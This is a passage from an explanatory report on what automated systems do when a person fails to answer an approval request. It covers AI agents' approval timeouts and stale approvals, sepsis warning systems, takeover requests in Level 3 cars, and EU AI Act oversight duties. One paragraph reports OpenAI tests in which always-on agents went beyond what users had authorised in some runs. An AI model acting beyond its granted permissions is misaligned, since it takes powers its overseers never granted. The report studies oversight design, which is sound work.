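| Proceed | If the agent has misidentified the data, customer records may be gone for good | If it is a false alarm, the employee can't work until someone reconnects the laptop |
| Keep waiting | Same as refusing for now, but a late yes may be out of date | Same as refusing for as long as the wait lasts |
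| Take a smaller, reversible step | Hide the data from the live service but keep it for 30 days | Block the laptop's connection to the suspicious address for an hour |

Refusing is clearly right for the database, because a few days' delay only uses some extra storage space, while a wrong deletion could ruin the company. For the laptop, refusing or waiting lets the attack continue.

Some invented figures make the difference clearer. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, L the damage if it is real and nobody isolates the computer, and C the cost of isolating a healthy one. Assume that isolation stops all the damage. Isolating has the lower expected cost when

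p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If an attack would cause $20,000 in losses and isolation would cost $200 in lost work, isolation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 1%. If deleting the correct test data saves $50 but deleting the wrong data costs $500,000, the agent would have to be more than 99.99% sure before it deleted anything without an answer.

The type of action doesn't settle the matter by itself. If the computer is a server that handles all of the company's orders, and isolating it by mistake costs $30,000, the threshold rises from 1% to 60%. Say the chance of a real attack is 20%. Refusing then has an expected cost of $4,000 and isolating the server costs $24,000. A smaller step that blocks only the suspicious address might prevent 70% of the damage and cost $500 in a false alarm. Its expected cost is

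0.2 × 0.3 × $20,000 + 0.8 × $500 = $1,600.

The smaller step is better than either refusing or isolating here, and it gives the agent time to phone someone. Cars that slow to a stop when the driver doesn't respond work in a similar way. But there isn't always a smaller step, and one that looks harmless may not be. Hiding the test data could break a program that depends on it, and an attacker may switch to another address within minutes.

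An agent can isolate the laptop while the manager sleeps without breaking the rule that silence is not consent, as long as an earlier decision gave it permission. For example, the company might have decided in March that the security agent may isolate any employee's laptop for up to two hours if nobody answers within three minutes. Without such a decision, the agent shouldn't isolate the laptop, however good its estimate of p, because it would be taking a power nobody had granted it.

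Although the agent already has permission to act, it asks the manager and waits three minutes so that she can veto the action. She might recognise the "attack" as a backup that she had scheduled. If nobody is awake, the short delay does little harm.

Attackers can also take advantage of whichever default a company chooses. If the agent treats silence as refusal, they can attack at 3 a.m., when nobody is likely to answer. If it treats silence as permission to isolate a machine, they can try to fake an attack on the order server so that the agent shuts it down. The company can reduce both risks by using different defaults for laptops and servers and by having someone on call at night.

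### Answers that come too late

A long time limit gives people more chance to answer, but some will answer after the situation has changed. Suppose the database agent asks at 2 p.m. to delete a table of test orders. At 5 p.m. a colleague adds real orders to the same table. At 9 p.m. the user finds the request on her phone, remembers the test orders and approves. Her decision would have been reasonable at 2 p.m., but the table now contains real orders too.

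Suppose, for illustration, that something relevant changes every eight hours on average, at a constant rate. The chance that it has changed is about 4% after 20 minutes, 63% after eight hours, and nearly 100% after Cloudflare's seven days.

Current frameworks protect against some related problems. Temporal gives each request an identifier and accepts an answer only if it matches the request now waiting, so an old approval can't apply to a newer request. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, an agent writes a short program, and the framework pauses the program before any action that needs approval. The framework records the waiting action and its details, so the model can't substitute a different one after the person has agreed.

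Neither protection covers a change in the outside world. When somebody approves a Code Mode action, the framework runs the program again but takes the results of earlier steps from its log instead of repeating them. This avoids problems such as sending the same email twice. But if the program looked up a list of customers on Monday and gets its approval on Thursday, it will still use Monday's list.

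Cloudflare's expense example likewise checks the claim before the wait but not after. This does no harm in the example because the only check is that the amount is more than zero. A real system might check that the department has enough money left, and the balance could change a lot in a week.

To prevent this, the agent should save the facts the decision depends on, such as the table's row count and the time of its last change, when it asks for approval. Once approval arrives, it should check them again immediately before acting. If the table had 4,000 rows at two o'clock and has 4,120 now, the agent should cancel the deletion and ask a new question. Where the database allows it, the agent should check and delete in a single operation, because another order could arrive between the two steps.

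If the agent asks again, it has to wait again, and the facts may change again in the meantime. The user can avoid this by attaching conditions to her approval. She could tell the agent to delete the table only if nobody has added anything since 2 p.m., or to buy the airline seat as long as it costs no more than $450 extra.

Mobilerun handles late answers by making each request expire after ten minutes. A user who comes back later has to send a new message, and the agent then asks again. If nobody returns for long enough, the agent reports the job as incomplete and says what it was waiting for. This takes a little more work, but the user answers a question the agent has just asked. That is useful only if the agent checks the situation again before asking.

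Developers could leave this to the model, relying on it to notice when circumstances change. OpenAI tested something similar on "dots", its always-on agents, which handle recurring work and follow up by email, text message and Slack. In each of 49 simulated tasks, the testers changed the conditions partway through, for example by withdrawing a permission. The agents passed 45 tasks, including all 17 in which permissions changed explicitly. OpenAI says the boundaries in the four they failed were somewhat ambiguous.

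But nobody tells an agent that a colleague has put real orders into a test table. A harder OpenAI test comes closer to this problem, giving agents a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for going beyond what the user had authorised when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe, and OpenAI says that a reasonable user might not strongly object to the moderate ones. Still, an agent seems more likely to misjudge its permissions as more happens after it receives them. Ordinary software should therefore compare the two row counts, because it will do so the same way every time.

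### Most work can wait

A developer could reasonably object that all this is too elaborate for agents that mostly write reports and sort expenses. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 survey of people who build and run agents, partly supports this objection. Most of the systems it covered could take minutes or longer to respond without causing a problem.

However, the survey measured how long people would wait for a slow agent, which can be very different from how long the agent's work can wait for a person. The user rebooking her flight may be happy for the agent to spend an hour searching, but once it finds a seat, she has ten minutes to answer. A company may not mind if its security agent takes all night to examine old logs, but if the agent finds an attack in progress, it needs a reply at once.

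Delays also add up. If a task needs eight approvals in sequence and each takes 20 minutes on average, the agent spends two hours and 40 minutes waiting. A team may be content to let an agent work for ten minutes but not to wait that long for it to finish.

The developer is probably still right about most requests, but if so, the short time limits in the examples are a mistake for most work. If deleting the test data can wait until tomorrow, there is no reason to cancel the request after five minutes, when the user may be back from lunch in half an hour. The agent can keep the question open, remind her in the afternoon, and check the table again when she answers.

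## Hospital sepsis warnings that need a clinician's confirmation

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Oczkowski, Rochwerg and colleagues, 2026) reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year.

Doctors have hours to treat sepsis, and sometimes less. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) advise giving antibiotics ideally within an hour of recognising probable sepsis or septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously. If sepsis is only possible and the patient isn't in shock, doctors can investigate first, but should give antibiotics within three hours if they are still concerned. The panel rates the evidence behind both limits as very low certainty. A patient with sepsis gets worse gradually, and nobody knows exactly when an answer to a warning comes too late.

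### An icon in the patient list

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University that looks for sepsis in electronic health records. It calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes and the patient's history. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a hospital that used it. There, TREWS gave a warning only if the patient also showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This delayed warnings but gave doctors something they could check at the bedside.

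The warning is an icon in the clinician's patient list. It doesn't page anyone or block the screen. A doctor who clicks the icon sees the measurements behind the warning, with the most influential ones starred. She can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the warning, or pause it until she knows more. A nurse can look at the warning first and pass it to someone who can prescribe.

Sepsis warnings differ from approval requests because a doctor can order antibiotics without ever opening TREWS, whereas a coding agent can't download its package until the programmer says yes. If the doctor ignores the icon, the patient gets the same care as without the warning, which may be good if a nurse has already spotted the problem. But like an approval request, the warning helps only if someone notices it and acts in time.

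### How many warnings got an answer

Henry and colleagues report that TREWS produced 31,591 warnings over two years in five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 53% of them within one hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. This response rate is high, since most such systems either have reported response rates of only 6–45% or need dedicated staff. Still, more than a quarter of the warnings remained unevaluated after three hours.

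TREWS flagged 82% of the patients who turned out to have sepsis. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the warnings they evaluated about such patients, and evaluated these warnings about as promptly as the others. Multiplying the rates gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 patients with sepsis:

- about 18 never triggered a warning
- about 22 triggered a warning that nobody evaluated within three hours
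- about 17 had a warning that a clinician evaluated in time but didn't confirm
- about 42 had a warning that a clinician confirmed within three hours.

Some of the other 58 or so were still treated, since doctors also recognise sepsis without help. But the model missed fewer patients than had warnings go unanswered for three hours, so a better model would solve less than half of the problem.

Clinicians in the emergency department were 22% more likely than others to evaluate a warning within three hours, after adjustment for other factors. So were clinicians who had recently used TREWS. Emergency staff work in the electronic record more consistently, so they have more chances to see the icon. Like the orange dot in Cursor, the icon works for people who keep returning to the screen where it appears. Prompt evaluations were less common in units that had received many warnings in the previous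 24 hours. Staff there may have had a form of approval fatigue, or they may just have been overworked.

### Confirmation within three hours

Adams and colleagues published the patient outcomes in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The main analysis covers the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they started antibiotics. The researchers compared patients whose warning a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose warning no one confirmed in that time.

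*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, an outside review, reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) in the group with prompt confirmations, a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%). These figures imply mortality of about 14.3% in that group and 17.6% in the comparison group. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent one death for about every 30 patients (20 to 59 across the confidence interval).

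Faster treatment is the obvious explanation. In the companion study of clinicians' behaviour, the median time from warning to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the warning within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or didn't evaluate it in time.

However, that comparison doesn't separate noticing a warning from believing it. A doctor who confirms sepsis has done both, so she orders antibiotics sooner than a colleague who has looked at the patient and decided that the warning is wrong. The mortality comparison has the same problem. The researchers also compared patients whose warnings a physician evaluated within three hours, whether or not she agreed, with those whose warnings weren't evaluated in that time. The difference in time to antibiotics was 1.12 hours (0.87 to 1.30). This is a better estimate of the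 delay caused by a missed warning, and it is still a long delay for a patient with sepsis.

### Late answers and busy wards

Late answers may also be a symptom of something else that harms patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering a warning has no effect at all. A quiet ward and a busy ward each have 1,000 patients with sepsis warnings. Staff on the quiet ward answer 80% of the warnings in time, and 14% of their patients die. Staff on the busy ward answer 50% in time, and because they also do everything else late, 20% of their patients die. Mortality among patients with a timely answer is then

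(800 × 14% + 500 × 20%) / 1,300 = 16.3%,

while among the rest it is

(200 × 14% + 500 × 20%) / 700 = 18.3%.

Answering the warnings promptly prevents no deaths, but it appears to prevent two per 100 patients. Comparing patients within each ward would remove this false benefit, but only if the researchers knew which ward was busy.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' symptoms and how ill they were. The companion study adjusted its antibiotic comparison for the patient's age, long-term illnesses, acute severity, symptoms and other possible diagnoses. It also adjusted for the shift, recent warnings and admissions in the unit, and the clinician's department and experience with TREWS. Both studies excluded patients whose treatment had begun before the warning, which removes cases where a quick confirmation merely recorded treatment already under way.

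These precautions are sensible but can't cover everything. A count of new admissions doesn't show that two nurses have called in sick. A doctor who already suspected sepsis may confirm the warning at once, and she would have ordered antibiotics soon anyway. One emergency doctor told Henry and colleagues that TREWS "can't help you with what it can't see", and a statistical adjustment that relies on the records can't account for what they leave out.

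The remaining bias could make a prompt response look more or less helpful than it was. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss warnings about sepsis patients with severe acute illness, which would make the unconfirmed group look worse. But they were also more likely to promptly evaluate warnings for patients over 70, who are generally more likely to die, which would make the prompt group look worse. Some of the researchers also stand to earn money from TREWS through a licence to a company that one of them founded.

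Prompt responses probably helped some patients, since the antibiotics came much sooner. The full 3.3 points probably overstates the benefit, because clinicians who answer warnings quickly are presumably attentive in other ways too. It would be unethical to assign doctors to answer late, but researchers can randomise whether doctors see a warning at all.

### What an open warning means

If a TREWS warning appears at 1 p.m. and the record still contains no evaluation at 4 p.m., several different things could have happened in between.

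| What happened | Evaluation in TREWS |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the icon | None |
| A doctor noticed it, meant to come back and forgot | None |
| A doctor noticed it and started treatment without filling in the TREWS page | None |
| A doctor examined the patient, found another cause and moved on | None |
| A doctor examined the patient and rejected the warning | Dismissed |
| A doctor dismissed the warning to clear it, without examining the patient | Dismissed |

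How the hospital should respond to an unconfirmed warning depends on why nobody confirmed it. If nobody noticed the icon, paging another doctor might save the patient's life. If a doctor has already examined the patient and found another cause, the page is an unnecessary interruption that makes the next one easier to ignore. An antibiotic order elsewhere in the record would show that treatment had begun, but a decision not to treat often leaves no such entry.

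A clinician who dismisses a warning has at least responded to it. The mortality study's main comparison groups dismissed warnings with unanswered ones, so it can't show which were more dangerous. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss warnings about patients who had sepsis but lacked its usual symptoms. When they did, a louder alert wouldn't have helped the patient much, because the clinician had already seen the warning.

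*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes an AI warning system in several Korean hospitals. With the system, patients with sepsis received stronger antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't directly measure whether staff acknowledged the alerts, so they couldn't tell whether the warnings had prompted faster treatment.

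Hospitals can keep more detailed logs of how staff respond to alarms. In *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock*, a rule-based alarm sounds at a terminal in the nursing station, and the nurse has five minutes to complete a first assessment. Staff must record when they received the alarm, finished the assessment and told the physician. If the physician hears about a patient 40 minutes late, the hospital can find out whether the nurse was slow to assess the patient or slow to make the call. The log starts only when someone receives the alarm, so the hospital would also need the computer's timestamp for the alert to know how long it went unnoticed.

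### Louder warnings and extra people

Before TREWS, the hospital in Henry and colleagues' interviews had tried an interruptive pop-up alert based on fixed rules. One doctor called it "irritating" because it kept telling her to reorder a blood test even after she had indicated that the patient didn't have sepsis. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians often named sepsis pop-ups as an example of unhelpful interruptions and rarely found them accurate or informative.

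Some warnings appear as pop-ups that a doctor must acknowledge before she can continue. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found that these were the most common form of alert in real-world use. Yet clinicians responded to 89% of warnings from TREWS, which did not interrupt them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023 from a widely used sepsis model by the software company Epic. In a separate test of a widely used commercial model, only 12% of positive predictions were right. Clinicians probably learn whether warnings are worth opening, and that may matter more than how intrusive they are.

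SCREEN, a randomised trial published by Arabi and colleagues in 2025, tested the effect of expecting staff to acknowledge each alert. It covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. The alerts used a simple rule rather than machine learning, and fired when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. Wards switched in random order from silent alerts that ran in the background to visible ones. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the visible alerts went to both the patient's nurse and physician.

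On wards with visible alerts, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73.4% of the patients who triggered them and physicians for 72.3%, according to Critical Care Reviews, which summarises trials. Care changed much less. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of these patients received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% on wards with silent alerts, and 14.2% had a lactate test, compared with 10.3%. Over the whole ward stay, 80.8% got new antibiotics, compared with 72.2%, and 60.3% had blood cultures, compared with 49.9%. Most of the patients who got antibiotics would probably have got them without a visible alert, so a hospital that counted only acknowledgements would greatly overestimate the alerts' effect.

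The effect on deaths is hard to interpret. In-hospital mortality was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. After adjustment for differences between wards and over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts. The trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, so adjustment was necessary, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment depends heavily on the statistical model. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality* criticises the paper for not discussing how small the unadjusted difference was. New dialysis treatment and emergency calls for cardiac arrest were more common with visible alerts.

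Trials of machine-learning warnings have also had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reviews a randomised trial by Scott and colleagues in which about 39% of patients got early sepsis treatment whether or not clinicians could see the septic-shock alert, and the time to antibiotics hardly changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that a machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital increased the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, perhaps because staff there were already quick.

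Adding another person looks more promising. The same review describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which the software flagged possible sepsis and also notified a pharmacist automatically. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The pharmacist may have helped by noticing a warning that the doctor had missed, or by getting the drugs ready sooner. Gallo and colleagues studied an alert for deteriorating patients that prompted a nurse and a physician to meet and discuss the case. Among patients whose risk scores were close to the alert threshold, the share who later needed a higher level of care was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert and meeting. The meeting makes the warning harder to overlook, but it also gets the nurse and physician to talk about the patient, and the study can't separate the two effects.

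None of these comparisons isolates the effect of having a nurse whose main job is to watch for warnings, or of showing the same prediction as a pop-up rather than an icon. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* describes a completed trial that comes closer. Its researchers randomly assigned patients to have a rule-based alert sent to the nurse, the prescriber or both, to compare how soon treatment began. Alerting both gives two people the chance to notice, though each may assume the other is already dealing with it.

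## Cars that ask the driver to take over, and what the law says about silence

A driver has only seconds to respond when her car asks her to take over, while doctors may have an hour or more to act on a sepsis warning. A car with conditional automation, which is Level 3 on the scale set by the engineering standards body SAE International, drives itself under certain conditions. The driver may do something else, such as read, as long as she takes over when the car asks. At Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Driverless taxis, which are higher on the scale, have no driver and request help from remote staff instead.

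*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for when a driver doesn't respond to a car's request to take over. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. A manufacturer has to show that its car meets the rules before the car is approved. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, limited the systems to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes while bringing themselves to a stop.

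### From closed eyes to a stopped car

The car has to monitor the driver before it issues a takeover request. The system won't switch on unless she is in her seat, belted and available to take over. While it is on, the car must keep detecting at least two separate signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch of the controls.

Suppose she falls asleep on the motorway, and the car uses the longest monitoring intervals that the regulation allows.

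| Seconds since the last signs that she was available | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 | Treats her as unavailable and gives a distinctive warning |
| 45 | Issues a takeover request with a visual signal plus sound, vibration or both, and stops any film or game on its own screen |
| 49 | Has made the request stronger by now and added a signal she can feel, which continues until the request ends |
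| 55 | May begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop |
| 59 to 64 | Comes to a standstill, if it starts the manoeuvre at once and brakes at the normal limit of 4 m/s² from 60 or 130 km/h |

At 130 km/h she would travel about two kilometres in the first 55 seconds, with the car still driving itself. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car has to ask her to take over straight away.

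The ten seconds between the request and the manoeuvre are a minimum, and the regulation sets no general maximum. It does require the car to ask early enough about anything it knows is coming, such as her motorway exit, to be able to stop first without her. At a steady 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, ten seconds of waiting followed by braking at 4 m/s² takes

36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 524 metres.

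So the car has to request a takeover more than half a kilometre before the exit, unless it slows down while it waits. For unexpected events such as roadworks, it has to make the request as soon as it detects them. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure, it may start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately.

During the manoeuvre the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down. It may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver, who can still take over at any point before the system switches off. The car has to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The system then switches off, and the car won't move again until somebody drives it.

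If the driver responds to a takeover request by just taking hold of the wheel, the request ends only if the car can also confirm that she is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. By contrast, a coding agent accepts a click even if the user hasn't read the prompt.

### How quickly drivers respond

Ten seconds is much longer than most drivers need to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times across 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no need to hurry.

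Some of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what slows drivers down.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |
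| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

A driver holding a phone has to put it down before she can steer. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the driving position than to perceive and process the request. The UN regulation requires the car to clear its own screen when it issues a takeover request, but this doesn't affect the driver's phone.

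Almost all of these studies used simulators, and it isn't clear which way that biases the results. People in a simulator expect something to happen, but they also know they can't get hurt. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, but those drivers may already have been watching the road.

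### The drivers the average leaves out

Liang and colleagues point out that takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers responding fairly quickly and a minority taking much longer. A time limit based on the mean may therefore leave slow drivers too little time.

A rough calculation shows how much the slow tail matters. Assume that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed data. The chance that a driver needs more than ten seconds is then

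P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ((ln 10 − ln m) / σ),

where T is her takeover time in seconds, m is the median, σ measures the spread and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% above the median, which corresponds to a σ of 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about one driver in 600 needs more than ten seconds. If a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds, the mean rises by half, but the share of drivers who need more than ten seconds rises roughly tenfold, to about one in 60.

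Even this leaves out people who never respond. When a participant in one of the studies didn't react at all, the researchers left that result out of the mean. Suppose one driver in 200 is asleep, ill or otherwise unreachable. Without handheld devices, the chance of getting no answer within ten seconds is

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0016 = 0.0066.

About three quarters of these failures come from people whose response times would never be included in the average. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what limit is safe, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Even so, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) repeats an earlier review's observation that most takeover research reports means.

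Good counts of drivers who don't respond are hard to find, partly because researchers have sensible reasons to exclude them. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, gave 118 drivers in a simulator eight seconds to take over before they reached a stationary vehicle. They excluded five participants from the analysis, for reasons that included technical problems, loss of control and no response to the request. At most five people, or 4%, therefore failed to respond, and the true number is probably lower. The study examined which mental abilities predict a successful takeover, so drivers who never tried were of little use to it, although they matter most for designing a fallback.

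Drivers who do respond may not be ready to drive. After noticing a request, a driver has to interpret it, look at the road again, choose an action, carry it out and stabilise the car, according to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026). A quick response can involve abrupt braking or a lurch to one side. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to their normal level of attention to the road ahead. A driver who takes over after nine seconds has met the deadline, but her attention may not yet be back to normal.

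Waking from sleep makes taking over harder. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues had 24 people nap in a simulator after a short night's sleep. The simulated car raised the backrest and sounded an alarm for 30 seconds before stopping. When drivers woke from the deeper stages of sleep, their hearts beat faster but their brain activity still showed low arousal, and an earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that they made more driving errors. The researchers recommend not waking people from those stages, or giving them time to recover before they have to drive.

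Giving every driver much more time wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a driver who gets a request too early may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long the particular driver will need and adding a buffer. A car that tracks the driver's eyes could allow more time if she is holding a phone, provided its sensors reach far enough ahead.

### Stopping when nobody answers

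The regulation handles silence better than most of the software in this report. The request appears within about a metre of the driver, so it can't end up on a muted laptop in another room. The car checks that she is available before asking her to take over, as OpenAI's watch mode did in a cruder way. The request includes vibration or another signal she can feel, so she can notice it without looking at a screen. It grows stronger within four seconds, and if she still doesn't respond, the car stops.

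The stop matters most because it helps protect against a crash even if the driver doesn't respond. In Schnebelen and colleagues' scenario, the car was travelling at about 110 km/h, roughly 244 metres from a stationary vehicle. In an earlier experiment with a similar scenario, 59% of participants hit another vehicle. But a car that meets the UN regulation must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle by itself, and braking at 4 m/s² from 110 km/h takes only 117 metres. Crash rates from such experiments are therefore better evidence of how well people take over than of how often approved cars would crash.

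Stopping on a motorway when the driver doesn't respond is itself dangerous. A car that can't change lanes is only allowed to use the system at up to 60 km/h, mostly in traffic jams. If its driver has a stroke, the car stops in its lane. The traffic around it is slow at first, but once the jam clears, other drivers come up at full speed behind a stationary car that its driver can't move. Faster systems must be able to change lanes, but there may be no hard shoulder to stop on, or no gap in the traffic to reach it.

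Suppose 100,000 cars each issue one takeover request a day. At the invented rates above, about 160 drivers would respond only after the ten seconds were up, most of them probably in time to prevent a complete stop. Another 500 wouldn't respond, and their cars would stop on the motorway. Continuing to drive might be safer in some of these cases. If a car issued the request only because the driver was asleep, and the road ahead is easy, it could in principle continue to the next lay-by, but it couldn't do so if it had issued the request because it could no longer detect the lane markings. The regulation leaves the stopping place fairly open, but it requires the manoeuvre to end in a standstill unless the driver takes over.

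A driver who does take over may also misunderstand how much of the driving the car is still doing. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, put 16 drivers on a Swedish motorway in a car that offered manual driving, Level 2 and a Level 3 mode that a hidden person operated. After leaving Level 3, some were confused about which mode they were in. The UN regulation reduces this risk by forbidding the car to switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed.

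The design is also inconvenient for the driver, who can't nap or move to the back seat and has to expect interruptions from tunnels, roadworks and bad weather. Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through real traffic jams in a car with simulated automation. The assessors generally kept watching the road even though they didn't have to. The rides were short and the assessors were experts, so ordinary commuters might relax more after a month. But if drivers feel they have to keep watching, the system isn't worth much to them.

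The requirement that drivers stay ready to take over may be part of the reason Level 3 systems have sold poorly. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series and that Mercedes was expected to drop its own from two models. The report describes an option that cost €6,000–€7,000, was of limited use and regularly deactivated. Makers of long-running software agents have little reason to copy a design that requires the user to stay.

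### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, approaches oversight very differently. Its Articles 14 and 26 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a water supply. They don't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle law, and they presumably don't cover most coding and shopping agents either.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

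- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor each system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk.

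Neither article sets a response time or a general rule for what happens when the overseer is absent. Suppose an AI system that controls the pressure in a city's water pipes requests permission at 3 a.m. to close a valve, and the engineer on duty has fallen asleep. She is competent, trained and authorized to refuse, and she has a working stop button. The Act requires the system to reach a safe state if she presses the button, while the United Nations regulation requires a car to reach one if the driver does nothing.

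The Act comes closest to a rule on silence in its provisions on biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Silence therefore has the same effect as a refusal, although the law can waive the requirement in areas such as policing and border control. For some police searches of recorded footage, Article 26 requires officers who haven't asked a court or other authority for authorisation beforehand to do so within 48 hours. This deadline does not apply to the authority's answer.

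For systems in listed areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, the amendments moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The non-binding 2026 Singapore Consensus covers agents in more detail. Its companion report on managing their risks accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with support from monitoring, batch review and other AI systems. It says developers should build ways for an agent to pause and ask, and the organisations that use the agent should choose the right mix of oversight methods. If one agent delegates work to others, whoever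 runs the software that coordinates them should keep the oversight coherent.

The agent platforms the report describes resume a paused agent only after an explicit decision, but the guidance doesn't set a time limit or cover what to do when waiting is dangerous. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. An organisation could test its overseers' reliability too. If they miss half of an agent's urgent requests, it shouldn't rely on them to answer the rest in time, however reliable the agent is.

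### Fixed times or general duties

There is a good case for the AI Act's general wording. The Act covers everything from marking exams to controlling water pressure, and no single response time could suit both. Companies also tend to treat a legal limit as a target. If the law allowed ten minutes, some would design for ten even where two would be safer. The limit may rest on weak evidence, or be out of date before legislators can change it. General wording also prevents a company from using the absence of a specific rule as an excuse. Even if the law doesn't mention sleep, a regulator could argue that nobody was effectively overseeing the water system while the engineer slept.

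But the regulator would probably make that argument after an accident. If the law states a time limit, an inspector can test the car beforehand by sitting still and timing its response. The manufacturer also has to decide what the car does when the ten seconds run out. A company subject only to a general duty can train its overseers and install a stop button without ever discussing what happens when nobody is at the desk.

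The UN regulation can be so precise because it covers one kind of product on one kind of road, and because researchers have timed thousands of drivers. It still uses general wording in places. The car must allow "sufficient time" for a safe takeover, and manufacturers must justify the signs they use to judge whether a driver is available.

A similar rule could work for other high-risk systems without a universal time limit. The law could require each provider to specify and test how long the overseer has to answer, how the system detects that she is absent, and what it does then. The AI Act already requires instructions that describe the oversight measures, so this would be a fairly small addition. For the water system, the provider might specify that if the engineer doesn't answer within two minutes, the system keeps the pressure where it is and phones her supervisor.

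## Many requests and few people: robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

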